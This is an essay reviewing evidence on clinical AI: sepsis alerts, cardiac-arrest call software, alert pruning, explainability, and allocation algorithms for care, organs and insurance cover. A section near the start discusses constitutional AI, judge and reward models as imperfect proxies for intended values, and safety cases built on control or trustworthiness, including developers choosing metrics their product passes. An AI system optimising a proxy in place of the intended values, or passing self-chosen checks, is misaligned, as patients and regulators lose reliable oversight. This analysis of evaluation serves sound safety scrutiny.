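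A constitution is a written statement of the values a model should follow. In constitutional AI, another language model, instead of people, uses the constitution to compare a model's answers, and a reward model learns to imitate its judgements. A doctor who disagrees with a principle can point to the sentence that states it, which she couldn't do if the values were only implicit in thousands of comparisons by contractors.

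*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) argues that existing constitutions are too general for medicine, and focuses on mental health. For example, a man with severe health anxiety might ask a chatbot every evening whether his headache is a brain tumour. A chatbot instructed only to be helpful and kind might reassure him again, but repeated reassurance can keep his anxiety going, and a therapist might gently decline to give it. Williams and colleagues want a clinical constitution that covers such situations, written with help from professional bodies and people with experience of illness. It would allow for different schools of therapy and cultures.

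A good constitution wouldn't be enough on its own. It affects the model's answers only through a judging model and then a reward model, and each is an imperfect stand-in for the intended values. If developers trained the judging model to please users, it may rate a reassuring answer higher even when it is given the constitution. A hospital would still have to test the finished model on cases, as it would any other model.

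There is little evidence yet on what happens when a system learns from the clinicians who use it. Kohane showed models examples of his decisions but didn't retrain the models. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that suggests ventilator settings and updates its estimate of each clinician's preferences after each cycle of advice. Fixed safety boundaries apply regardless of those preferences. This is closer to real tuning than Kohane's work, although it doesn't retrain a language model on clinicians' preferences.

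In tests on replayed intensive-care records and in expert review, the system's suggestions became more acceptable and clinicians needed fewer rounds of interaction to reach a setting. Neither result shows that patients would do better. A system that learns one doctor's habits will be less likely to suggest departing from them, and a patient's recommended settings could change when the next shift arrives. It would be safer to let such a system learn how a clinician likes to work, such as how gradually she adjusts the settings, and leave the goals of treatment to an explicit decision.

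### A case for trusting a system's values

Williams and colleagues propose that developers should have to show "alignment plausibility" before a regulator approves a health product based on a language model. The name comes from biological plausibility, the argument that a drug or device works through a known mechanism. The developer would have to explain how the product's values, training and oversight make good outcomes likely, and support that explanation with evidence gathered before and after release.

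| Level | In human practice | For an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Professional and ethical codes | A clinical constitution |
| Training | Years of supervised learning | Selected training data, and feedback informed by clinicians |
| Oversight | Regular clinical supervision | Monitoring across many conversations, with a way to escalate problems |

TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product, illustrates this. Its developer makes one claim at each level and supports it with evidence. If monitoring shows that users are becoming dependent on the product, the developer has to revise the constitution or the training. A filter that checks single messages would probably miss this dependence, because each message might look harmless by itself.

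In a safety case, a developer can argue that an AI system is unable to cause harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that people can trust the system even though it could cause harm. A therapy chatbot can say harmful things, and filters miss harms that develop slowly, so Williams and colleagues think its developer has to argue that people can trust it. They admit that researchers are currently least able to support this argument.

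The proposal is useful because its three levels depend on each other. A hospital can't tell from the constitution alone whether training worked, and it needs agreed values to know what counts as a failure when it monitors the system. The proposal also applies to the whole product, including the instructions and filters a vendor adds to the underlying model.

But plausibility is weak evidence in medicine. Doctors once gave certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which made biological sense, until a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths. A sensible account of a chatbot's training could also be wrong. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence that the system follows its values in practice, but they would leave the choice of measures largely to the developer, with regulators free to set minimum expectations. Regulators should set them, because a developer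 that picks its own measures can pick ones that its product passes. The proposal also doesn't include a trial on a real product, so nobody knows whether regulators could use it to tell a good system from a poor one with a well-written application.

### Who settles a conflict

All of these methods need somebody to decide whose values count when a patient, a hospital and the public want different things. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) arranges values in three tiers, with universal values at the top, then those of a country or industry, then those of an organisation. Higher tiers constrain lower ones. This works for a hospital, which can't write a protocol that breaks national law. But the survey leaves out individual values, and adding the patient as the lowest tier would be a mistake.

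An adult who is able to decide can normally refuse a treatment, whatever the hospital would prefer. He has less authority when he asks for one. For example, he can't oblige a doctor to prescribe antibiotics for a cold. A decision support system should therefore remove an option when the patient refuses it, but a request should lead to a discussion about whether the treatment would help him and whether the hospital can provide it.

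Treating money as one more value, as VALAWAI plans to do in the tool for Hospital del Mar, causes problems. In the invented example, suppose that transfer scores highest on cost efficiency because another hospital would pay for the care. BPR would then put transfer back on the list, although ward treatment is better for the patient on three principles and no worse on the fourth. The doctor would see four options that all appear reasonable, even though one is listed only because it saves her employer money.

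It would be better to compare treatments on the patient's values first, and use cost only to choose between those that are about equally good for him. If the hospital can't afford a treatment, its board should say so in a rule that applies to everyone and that patients can challenge. The doctor at the bedside doesn't have the authority to set the budget or know what the money would do elsewhere.

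The same applies to harms to the public, such as antibiotic resistance. A health authority can set limits on prescribing, perhaps using weights elicited from the public, and a hospital can build them into its system. But if designers add resistance as a penalty in the system's reward, a doctor who sees a recommendation for a narrower antibiotic can't tell whether it is the best drug for her patient or a compromise to protect the public. The system should show her the recommendation with and without the public limit. If they differ, she can tell the patient why and knows which authority to ask for an exception.

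## Alerts, monitoring and accountability in a hospital

Once a hospital has chosen a system and decided whose values it should follow, it can find out in stages whether the system works on its own wards. In a silent trial, the system runs on live records but staff don't see its output. For local validation, the hospital compares that output with what happened to its own patients. At go-live, staff start to see the alerts. From then on, somebody has to monitor the system and correct or withdraw it if it fails.

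At each stage, an explanation can help the people who run the system find a fault, but they need outcome data to tell whether patients are better off.

| Stage | What an explanation can add | What only outcome data can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent trial | Which inputs drive the scores, such as antibiotics that a doctor has already ordered | How many cases the system would have caught, and how early |
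| Local validation | Possible reasons why accuracy differs between wards | Whether the system is accurate enough here, at the chosen threshold |
| Go-live | A reason to check or doubt one alert | Whether patients get treatment sooner and do better |
| Monitoring | Which input has changed, if scores start to drift | Whether accuracy or patients' outcomes have got worse |
| Correction or withdrawal | Which rule or input to change | Whether the change helped, and whether patients do as well without the system |

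### A sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Wong and colleagues say that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them locally. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's model when Wong's group at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the group reviewed 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients.

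Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of the flagged patients (12%) had sepsis, so the model missed 67% of the cases. Most of the 843 received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183, about one for every 38 stays the model flagged.

Epic had reported better results for its sepsis prediction tool. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An explanation of a patient's score could not have revealed this, because it shows how the model reached the score, not how Epic measured the model's accuracy. It might have revealed a different fault, the model's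 use of antibiotics as a predictor.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the same version on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself. Across the external tests that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital can't predict from such a wide range how well the model will work on its own wards, and it may not find a published test from a similar hospital. The trade publication TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health found only 22 external studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites.

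The second version is better than the first. Wong and colleagues compared the two at four health systems in 2026, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases. Of the patients the second version flagged, 13% to 26% had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. When the second version was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for eight hours after each alert, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

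These figures come from hospitals where the second version was already sending alerts, and alerts can change the data used to judge them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. If an alert goes off for a man whose kidneys are failing from dehydration, and his doctor responds by ordering cultures and antibiotics, the man may count as a sepsis case and the false alarm as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that the proportion of patients with sepsis did not change after the switch. That is somewhat reassuring, but a stable proportion could hide changes in which patients doctors test and treat.

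A silent trial avoids the problem because nobody responds to the scores. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and couldn't turn them off. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version in the background at their nine hospitals. But a silent trial can't show whether doctors would have treated anybody sooner, and the 2026 comparison was not designed to measure deaths. These studies provide good evidence that the model predicts sepsis better than it used to, but they don't show that it saves lives.

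### Listening for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Copenhagen's emergency service tested it in a randomised trial, with disappointing results. Fewer than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of these arrests. The caller has to start chest compressions quickly, because a patient who goes 15 minutes without them is unlikely to survive. When the software detects a likely arrest, it alerts the dispatcher, who has to ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and then decides for herself what to do.

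On past calls, the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and recognised them faster, sometimes by minutes. The randomised trial confirmed the software's performance but also found a problem that validating the software alone would have missed. Dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

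Researchers and practitioners from medicine, computer science and the social sciences assessed the system in workshops. They suggested that dispatchers may not have trusted it. It produced many false alarms and gave no reasons for them. False alarms are hard to avoid when the condition is rare. If 100 calls in 10,000 concern a cardiac arrest, and a system detects 85 of them but wrongly alerts on 3% of the other 9,900 calls, it produces 297 false alarms, more than three for every correct alert.

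Amann and colleagues then considered two options. The developers could leave the system unexplained and rely on excellent performance in trials, including on calls in every Danish dialect and accent. But dispatchers would have to trust the system during the trial, before they had results to justify that trust. Alternatively, the system could highlight the words in the call that had triggered the alert. Dispatchers would need to understand these at a glance, and someone would have to check that the highlighted words had influenced the result.

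Amann and colleagues concluded that whether a clinical system needs explanations has to be decided case by case. It depends on whether accurate explanations are technically possible, how well developers have validated them, who will use them, how much time those people have, and what part the system plays in the decision. They also warned against laws that would require explainability everywhere. This position is more cautious than that of the 2020 paper, also led by Julia Amann, which held that each of the main principles of medical ethics requires explainability.

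They also argue that without an explanation the Copenhagen software doesn't really support a decision, since a dispatcher can only obey it or ignore it. That seems too strong. A smoke alarm comes with no explanation either, but people still go and check for a fire, and the dispatcher can check by asking about the patient's breathing. Her difficulty is that she asked the same question a minute ago and may not believe the answer has changed.

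Nobody has tested whether highlighted words would help the dispatcher. They might prompt a better question, such as what the caller meant by "snoring", but they might also give the dispatcher a reason to dismiss a correct alert, because the software is most useful when it picks up something that dispatchers consider unimportant. Heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased advice in the vignette experiment on respiratory failure, so highlighted words may not help here either. A second trial could compare alerts with and without them, and could also test a simpler rule that the dispatcher tells the caller to start compressions after any alert unless the caller confirms that the patient is breathing normally. The service would first have to decide how many unnecessary compressions it would accept to catch one more arrest.

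### Repairing alerts at Vanderbilt

Explanations can also help the team that maintains the alerts. Most hospital alerts come from simple rules, such as recommending a cholesterol test for any woman over 45 who hasn't had one. The rules often leave out obvious exceptions, such as patients in hospice care. Clinicians who keep dismissing pointless alerts may start dismissing important ones too.

In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions missing from the alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They collected all 2,991,823 occasions in 2019 and 2020 when one of 139 alerts went off. Staff had accepted 12.3% of them. The researchers used 2,689 facts about the patient, the user and the setting to train models to predict whether the user would accept each alert. The best model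 had an AUROC of 0.919.

The researchers then used three explanation methods, including anchors, to turn the patterns into if-then rules. For example, a rule might be that if the patient is on the postnatal ward, staff will probably reject the warning about painkillers in pregnancy. The suggested fix is to stop showing the warning there. The researchers kept a rule only if staff had rejected more than 98% of the alerts it covered and it passed several other statistical tests. This left 1,727 suggestions.

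Liu and colleagues classed 96 of the 1,727 suggestions, or under 6%, as helpful. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had already made, and clinicians approved the other 20 in interviews. The low share doesn't mean that experts rejected all the others, because by spring 2023, 702 of the 1,727 applied to situations that no longer triggered an alert, often because the hospital had retired it.

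| Alert | Suggested exception | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain painkillers are unsafe in pregnancy | Patients on the postnatal ward | The hospital had already added it in August 2020 |
| Genetic data can guide the first doses of warfarin, a blood thinner | Visits to the anticoagulation clinic | Clinicians agreed, since almost none of these patients are new to the drug |
| Offer naloxone to patients at risk of an opioid overdose | Visits for a repeat prescription | A committee was divided and kept the alert because of Tennessee law |
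| The patient has screened positive for suicidal thoughts | Staff logged in under a psychiatric consultation department | Clinicians rejected it and suggested retraining the staff |

With all 96 changes in place, 278,807 of the alerts, or 9.3%, would not have gone off. Two alerts account for 92% of this reduction. One prompts staff to confirm that a patient has arrived in bed, and the other flags an unfinished review of the patient's medicines. Vanderbilt had just spent six months cleaning up its alerts with 28 clinicians, so Liu and colleagues reasonably expect larger gains in hospitals that have done less of this work.

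The suicide alert shows the main danger of the method. The rules describe what staff do, and staff sometimes ignore an alert they ought to follow. If software had applied the suggestions automatically, it would have removed a safety check that staff were neglecting. The clinicians who reviewed the rule instead identified a training problem, which is also useful to know.

The study was retrospective, so it can't show whether fewer alerts would improve care. Under the 98% rule, an exception can remove up to two accepted alerts in every hundred. That hardly matters for reminders about bed transfers, but for a drug warning, the hospital should review the accepted cases before approving the exception and count the relevant errors afterwards.

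### Is a validated black box enough?

Some philosophers and doctors think that clinicians don't need an explanation of a system that has passed proper tests. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. Its supporters point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because randomised trials have shown that they work. They argue that doctors should also be able to use an opaque AI system if it meets the same standard.

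Holm accepts this for some decisions but not for those that doctor and patient make together. He borrows an example in which a system advises a woman with breast cancer to have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it prefers this operation to the alternatives, so they have little to discuss. Holm therefore thinks such decisions require an explanation of the output.

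The woman needs to compare the likely results of her options, and estimates of those results have to come from outcome data. An accuracy figure alone is not enough, and a list of influential inputs might not help her much.

The comparison with drugs is also weak because a given score from Epic's second model means different things in different hospitals, whereas a tablet contains the same dose everywhere. Calling a model "validated" therefore means little without stating where it was validated, on which patients and against what definition.

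Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that clinicians need an institutional explanation, which covers who designed and tested the system, what they wanted it to do, how clinicians took part, where it is unreliable, and when somebody will check it again. In their view, accuracy scores and post-hoc explanations are useful to a doctor only if she already has grounds to trust the people behind them. They compare this with a consent form for surgery, which reassures a patient because he already trusts the surgeon's training and the bodies that oversee it.

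One example is a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. Clinics often took blurred or badly lit ones, which the system read poorly or not at all, and using it became a burden on the nurses. Unlike a heat map, a plain statement of the required image quality might have alerted a clinic to this problem before it adopted the system.

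Institutional explanations also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was defensible when the alternatives were rumour and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and hospitals could no longer justify using the model without an independent test.

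They also describe a friend who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make the cancer less likely to return, and the staff pressed her to have it. They couldn't tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it handled best or when anyone had last evaluated it. She had to weigh the prediction against how miserable the treatment made her. An institutional explanation would have helped her judge the prediction, but not decide how much misery a lower risk was worth.

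The risk in their proposal is that the institution vouches for itself. A vendor can describe its careful design process at length and still have counted cases by billing codes. The explanation therefore needs figures and definitions that an outsider can check. With those, it is mostly a well-written account of the validation and its limits, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

### What colleagues ask each other

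Both views concern one clinician and one system, but hospital staff also have to justify their decisions to each other and to the hospital, in ways that colleagues accept as proper practice. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) call this organisational accountability in *Holding AI to Account*, which draws on their observations of breast cancer care in Britain.

In one screening programme that researchers observed, two radiologists read each mammogram. The first recorded a decision and a few words, such as "new", on a form that also contained the radiographer's notes about the woman. A stranger would learn little from the form, but the second radiologist knew what a competent colleague would have looked for and could agree or disagree with the first's decision.

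The researchers also observed a trial of software designed to replace the first radiologist. It marked suspicious areas without giving reasons, so the radiologists had to supply their own. One dismissed a row of marks because they were "all on innocent things". Another had noticed that the software often marked flaws along the edge of the film. Over time they learned to recognise patterns in its marks, but their understanding was probably incomplete and partly wrong because they didn't know how the software worked.

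A certificate of validation could have explained why the hospital used the software, but the clinicians had to decide about a particular spot, and the certificate could not have explained why the software had marked it. The software never showed an improvement in real use, and nobody adopted it. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing explanations. But the software also produced many false marks, as the Copenhagen system produced many false alarms, and in both projects the effect of these errors cannot be separated from that of the missing explanations.

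In the cancer team meetings, doctors, nurses and administrators discussed each patient in a fixed order. The responsible doctor gave the history, the radiologist and the pathologist reported their findings, and the team agreed on the next step and wrote it down. People could take a lot for granted because they knew each other's roles. When a result was surprising, they asked whoever had the relevant knowledge to explain it. When an AI system contributes to such a meeting, the team needs somebody in the room who can explain its output.

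This suggests that an institutional explanation may be enough for routine results that nobody disputes, but that for a disputed result the team also needs case-specific evidence they can check, such as the part of the scan or the sentence in the notes that the system relied on. The observations are old, and today's systems are much more accurate. Procter and colleagues reply that professionals will still have to justify their decisions whatever the technology. This seems right, although they may have to do so less often if the system is rarely wrong.

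Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output, while the experts tended to emphasise technical characteristics and performance figures. Like the radiologists, the clinicians learned about systems by trying them out. They largely left trust and accountability to institutions, as Theunissen and Browning would expect, but said they had limited legal and organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong.

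Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is. But it is a serious problem for institutional explanations, because a doctor who trusts a system because the hospital vouches for it relies on someone there to keep checking it, and needs to know whom to call when it goes wrong.

### A record for each system

A hospital committee can keep most of what these people need on one page. Ko (2026) lists what to check in a predictive system: what it predicts and how far ahead, calibration, thresholds, drift, external validation and the number of alerts. The record below adds who is responsible and what would make the hospital stop using the system. The example is the hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

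| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System, version and person responsible | Sepsis alert, version 2; the deputy medical director can switch it off |
| Use and limits | Prompts a nurse to examine an adult; not for children, and not a reason to limit treatment |
| Prediction target | Sepsis by the research definition, within 12 hours |
| Who tested it, and on whom | The hospital's own analysts, in a silent trial on 1,000 patients |
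| Threshold and reason | 10%, because the committee judged that catching a case does nine times as much good as a false alert does harm |
| Results | 40 of 50 cases caught, with 160 false alerts |
| Effect on care | Time to antibiotics is under review; effect on deaths unknown |
| Explanation shown to staff | Main contributing findings; no evidence yet that they improve decisions |
| Problems and changes | Errors, overruled alerts and staff complaints, with the date of each correction |
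| Next check and stopping rule | In six months and after every update; switch off if fewer than 10% of alerts are correct |

For a language model, Ko's list instead covers which tasks the model may do, whether staff can trace its sources, how the hospital controls invented statements and new versions, who checks the output, and whether the model may write in the patient's record or act by itself. The committee should add the results of its own test of the model's values.

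Some entries will overlap with documents that the law requires from developers, but the hospital has to supply the local results and the name of the person responsible. Doctors and nurses should be able to open the record from the alert itself. The committee should pay most attention to the entry on the effect on care, which is the easiest to leave blank. If that effect is still listed as "unknown" after a year, the hospital could introduce the alerts on some wards before others, in random order, and compare patient outcomes.

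## Deciding who gets care across a health system

Health systems use algorithms to allocate limited care, including donated organs, insurance cover and extra help for people with complicated illnesses. Unlike a sepsis alert, these algorithms can give care to one patient at the expense of another. A fault in one of them can harm thousands of people without any single decision looking wrong. It therefore matters what the algorithm is designed to achieve, who chose that goal, and what kind of explanation would reveal a fault.

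### Spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to find them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product that gives each patient a risk score. The software covers 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

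The software was meant to find people who were going to get sick, but it predicted how much their care would cost, which it did accurately. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more active chronic conditions and more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

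Black patients made up 17.7% of those who received extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. A programme with 1,000 places would then have 465 Black patients instead of 177, and 288 other patients would lose their places unless the programme grew.

An explanation of one patient's score would probably not have revealed the problem. For example, two women might have the same four chronic conditions. One sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,000. The software predicts both costs correctly. Feature attribution for the second woman would accurately show that having few appointments and prescriptions lowered her score. A doctor might even find this reassuring, because healthy people also have few appointments.

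The fault appears when researchers compare the health of Black and White patients with similar scores. If the score measured need, the two groups would be equally sick on average. Comparing spending would not have revealed the fault, because Black and White patients with equal scores cost about the same. So whoever checks an algorithm also has to decide what equal treatment means.

The developers chose cost as the target, and health systems accepted that choice when they bought the software. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the choice as typical of the industry. Cost is a convenient target because every insurer records it, and a health system that only wanted to forecast its spending could defend using it. Similarly, the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk suited insurers but not doctors deciding whom to admit.

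Predicting illness instead of cost would be much better, but it is still a choice about whom to prioritise, because the sickest patients aren't always the ones who gain most from a nurse's weekly phone call. To give places to those who would benefit most, a health system would have to estimate the benefit, ideally from a randomised trial.

### Weights for kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor who is incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors. For example, Ann's husband gives a kidney to Bob, and Bob's sister gives one to Ann. Some swaps involve three or four pairs, and the operations in a swap happen at the same time so that no donor can back out halfway. Software searches for the best set of swaps.

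Most kidney exchanges give some transplants more weight than others, and committees often set these weights in an opaque, ad hoc way. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried getting the weights from the public instead.

The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, what a kidney policy morally should and should not take into account. Age was mentioned most often, with 80 mentions for including it and 10 against. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 for and 5 against, and general health had 44 for and 9 against. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated its lead.

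For the second survey, they made up eight patients who differed on these three points. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get the kidney, which produced 8,092 choices. The researchers then fitted a weight w to each patient so that

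P(people prefer patient i to patient j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If two patients have weights of 3 and 1, people should prefer the first 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 300 and 100 would give the same result. The fitted weights, with the favourite patient's set at 1, were as follows:

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
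| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The weights in the first two rows show that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. They don't show that the first patient's life is worth four times the second's, because they measure how many people agree on a choice rather than how strongly they prefer it. Even a slight preference would produce an enormous gap between two weights if everybody shared it.

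Freedman and colleagues therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. If several sets of swaps reach that number, it picks the set with the highest total weight, so favouring a patient never reduces the number of transplants. In the simplest case, one pair could swap with either of two others. Two people get a kidney either way, and without weights, which swap happens depends on technical details of the software.

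The size of the weights can still matter in principle. Suppose one set of swaps saves the patients in the first and last rows of the table, and another saves two patients like the one in the second row. With the fitted weights, the first set has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and with those the second set has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. The two versions gave nearly identical results in their simulations, so cases like this must have had little effect.

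In five-year simulations, the software matched about 62% of pairs with or without the weights. With them, it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this effect was on pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has type O blood. The weights greatly reduced the chance of a match for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood, but barely reduced it for one whose blood type was easier to match.

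The survey respondents had not voted on blood type. A patient who asked why he had missed out could be told, accurately, that he had lost a tie to someone younger, and he could then object to the use of age. But he couldn't learn from that answer that the policy mainly affects people with his blood type, which became clear only in a simulation of the whole pool.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights. Their respondents, recruited on Mechanical Turk, may not represent the public and had no expert advice on, for example, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They took an average of seven minutes, including reading the instructions, so they spent at most 15 seconds on each choice on average.

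### Age and livers in Britain

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used an algorithm to allocate livers since 2018. Its National Liver Offering Scheme uses a Transplant Benefit Score to match each liver with the patient likely to benefit most. The agency expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* objects that the score often favours older patients because they are at the highest risk of dying. It uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor. The site acknowledges that younger patients waited longer even before 2018, but says the gap has been widening.

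Researchers agree that liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients after the score came in. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report this shift in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, and also report that death rates became equal across ages and that fewer people died after a short time on the waiting list.

The algorithm is meant to maximise life-years, yet it favours older people, who have fewer years left. One reason is that its score counts survival only over the next five years. The invented figures below show how much difference this limit can make.

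| | Younger patient | Older patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected years alive out of the next five, without → with a transplant | 3.5 → 4.5 | 1.5 → 4.0 |
| Gain over five years | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Expected years alive in total, without → with a transplant | 6 → 30 | 2 → 10 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 24 | 8 |

The older patient ranks first for the liver if life-years are counted over five years, but the younger one ranks first if they are counted over a lifetime, so "maximise life-years" doesn't settle who gets it. A short limit avoids relying on unreliable predictions decades ahead and putting older patients at a permanent disadvantage. But the limit is a value judgement, and a young patient wouldn't find it in a list of the facts behind his score.

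Comparing age groups shows the effect of the score, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong. The cost study did show a wrong, since hardly anyone would defend giving sicker people less help because they had been getting less care. But the older patients who now receive livers would often have died sooner without them, so people who accept all the figures can still disagree about whether the most urgent patient should come before the one with the most years to gain.

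The experts on the Liver Advisory Group make this decision when they write the allocation policy for NHS Blood and Transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022 and continues to monitor the scheme. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a version of the policy that took effect in October 2025, lists two changes, neither of which addresses the complaint about age. One raises the maximum number of livers accepted at any time from three to four, and the other updates the criteria for splitting a liver.

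### How an insurer's aim differs from a patient's

When an algorithm helps to decide insurance cover, the insurer gains if the patient gets less care. Medicare is the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many of them choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment for each member and pays for that member's care. The insurer often requires prior authorisation, so a doctor must get its approval before treating the patient. The sums are large. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites an average Medicare payment of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023.

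Suppose another week in a nursing facility would cost the insurer $4,000 and cut a patient's risk of going back to hospital from 30% to 15%. A return to hospital would cost the insurer $15,000, so the extra week would save it an average of 0.15 × $15,000 = $2,250. Paying for the week would leave the insurer $1,750 worse off, so an algorithm that minimised the insurer's costs would end the stay. The patient, who pays little of the bill, would be better off staying. A public body might ask whether avoiding a return to hospital is worth a net cost of about $11,700 ($1,750 ÷ 0.15).

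### What is known about nH Predict

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, says the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023.

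The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements, which say that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The company denies this, and told The Minnesota Star Tribune in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in September.

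No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date in December 2027. Those dates may change, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September required the parties to propose new deadlines. Other insurers face similar suits. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that Cigna patients have asked a court to approve a class of 3 million.

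The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions, who oversaw it, and how much the company expected to save. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, which the judge considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs will therefore get something close to the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning recommend. This suits a dispute about who made the decisions, but it won't show whether the tool's estimates were accurate.

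The 90% error rate that social media posts attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both numbers are right, they show only that at least about 0.18% of denials were wrong. The true share could be far higher, but nobody can work it out from appeals alone.

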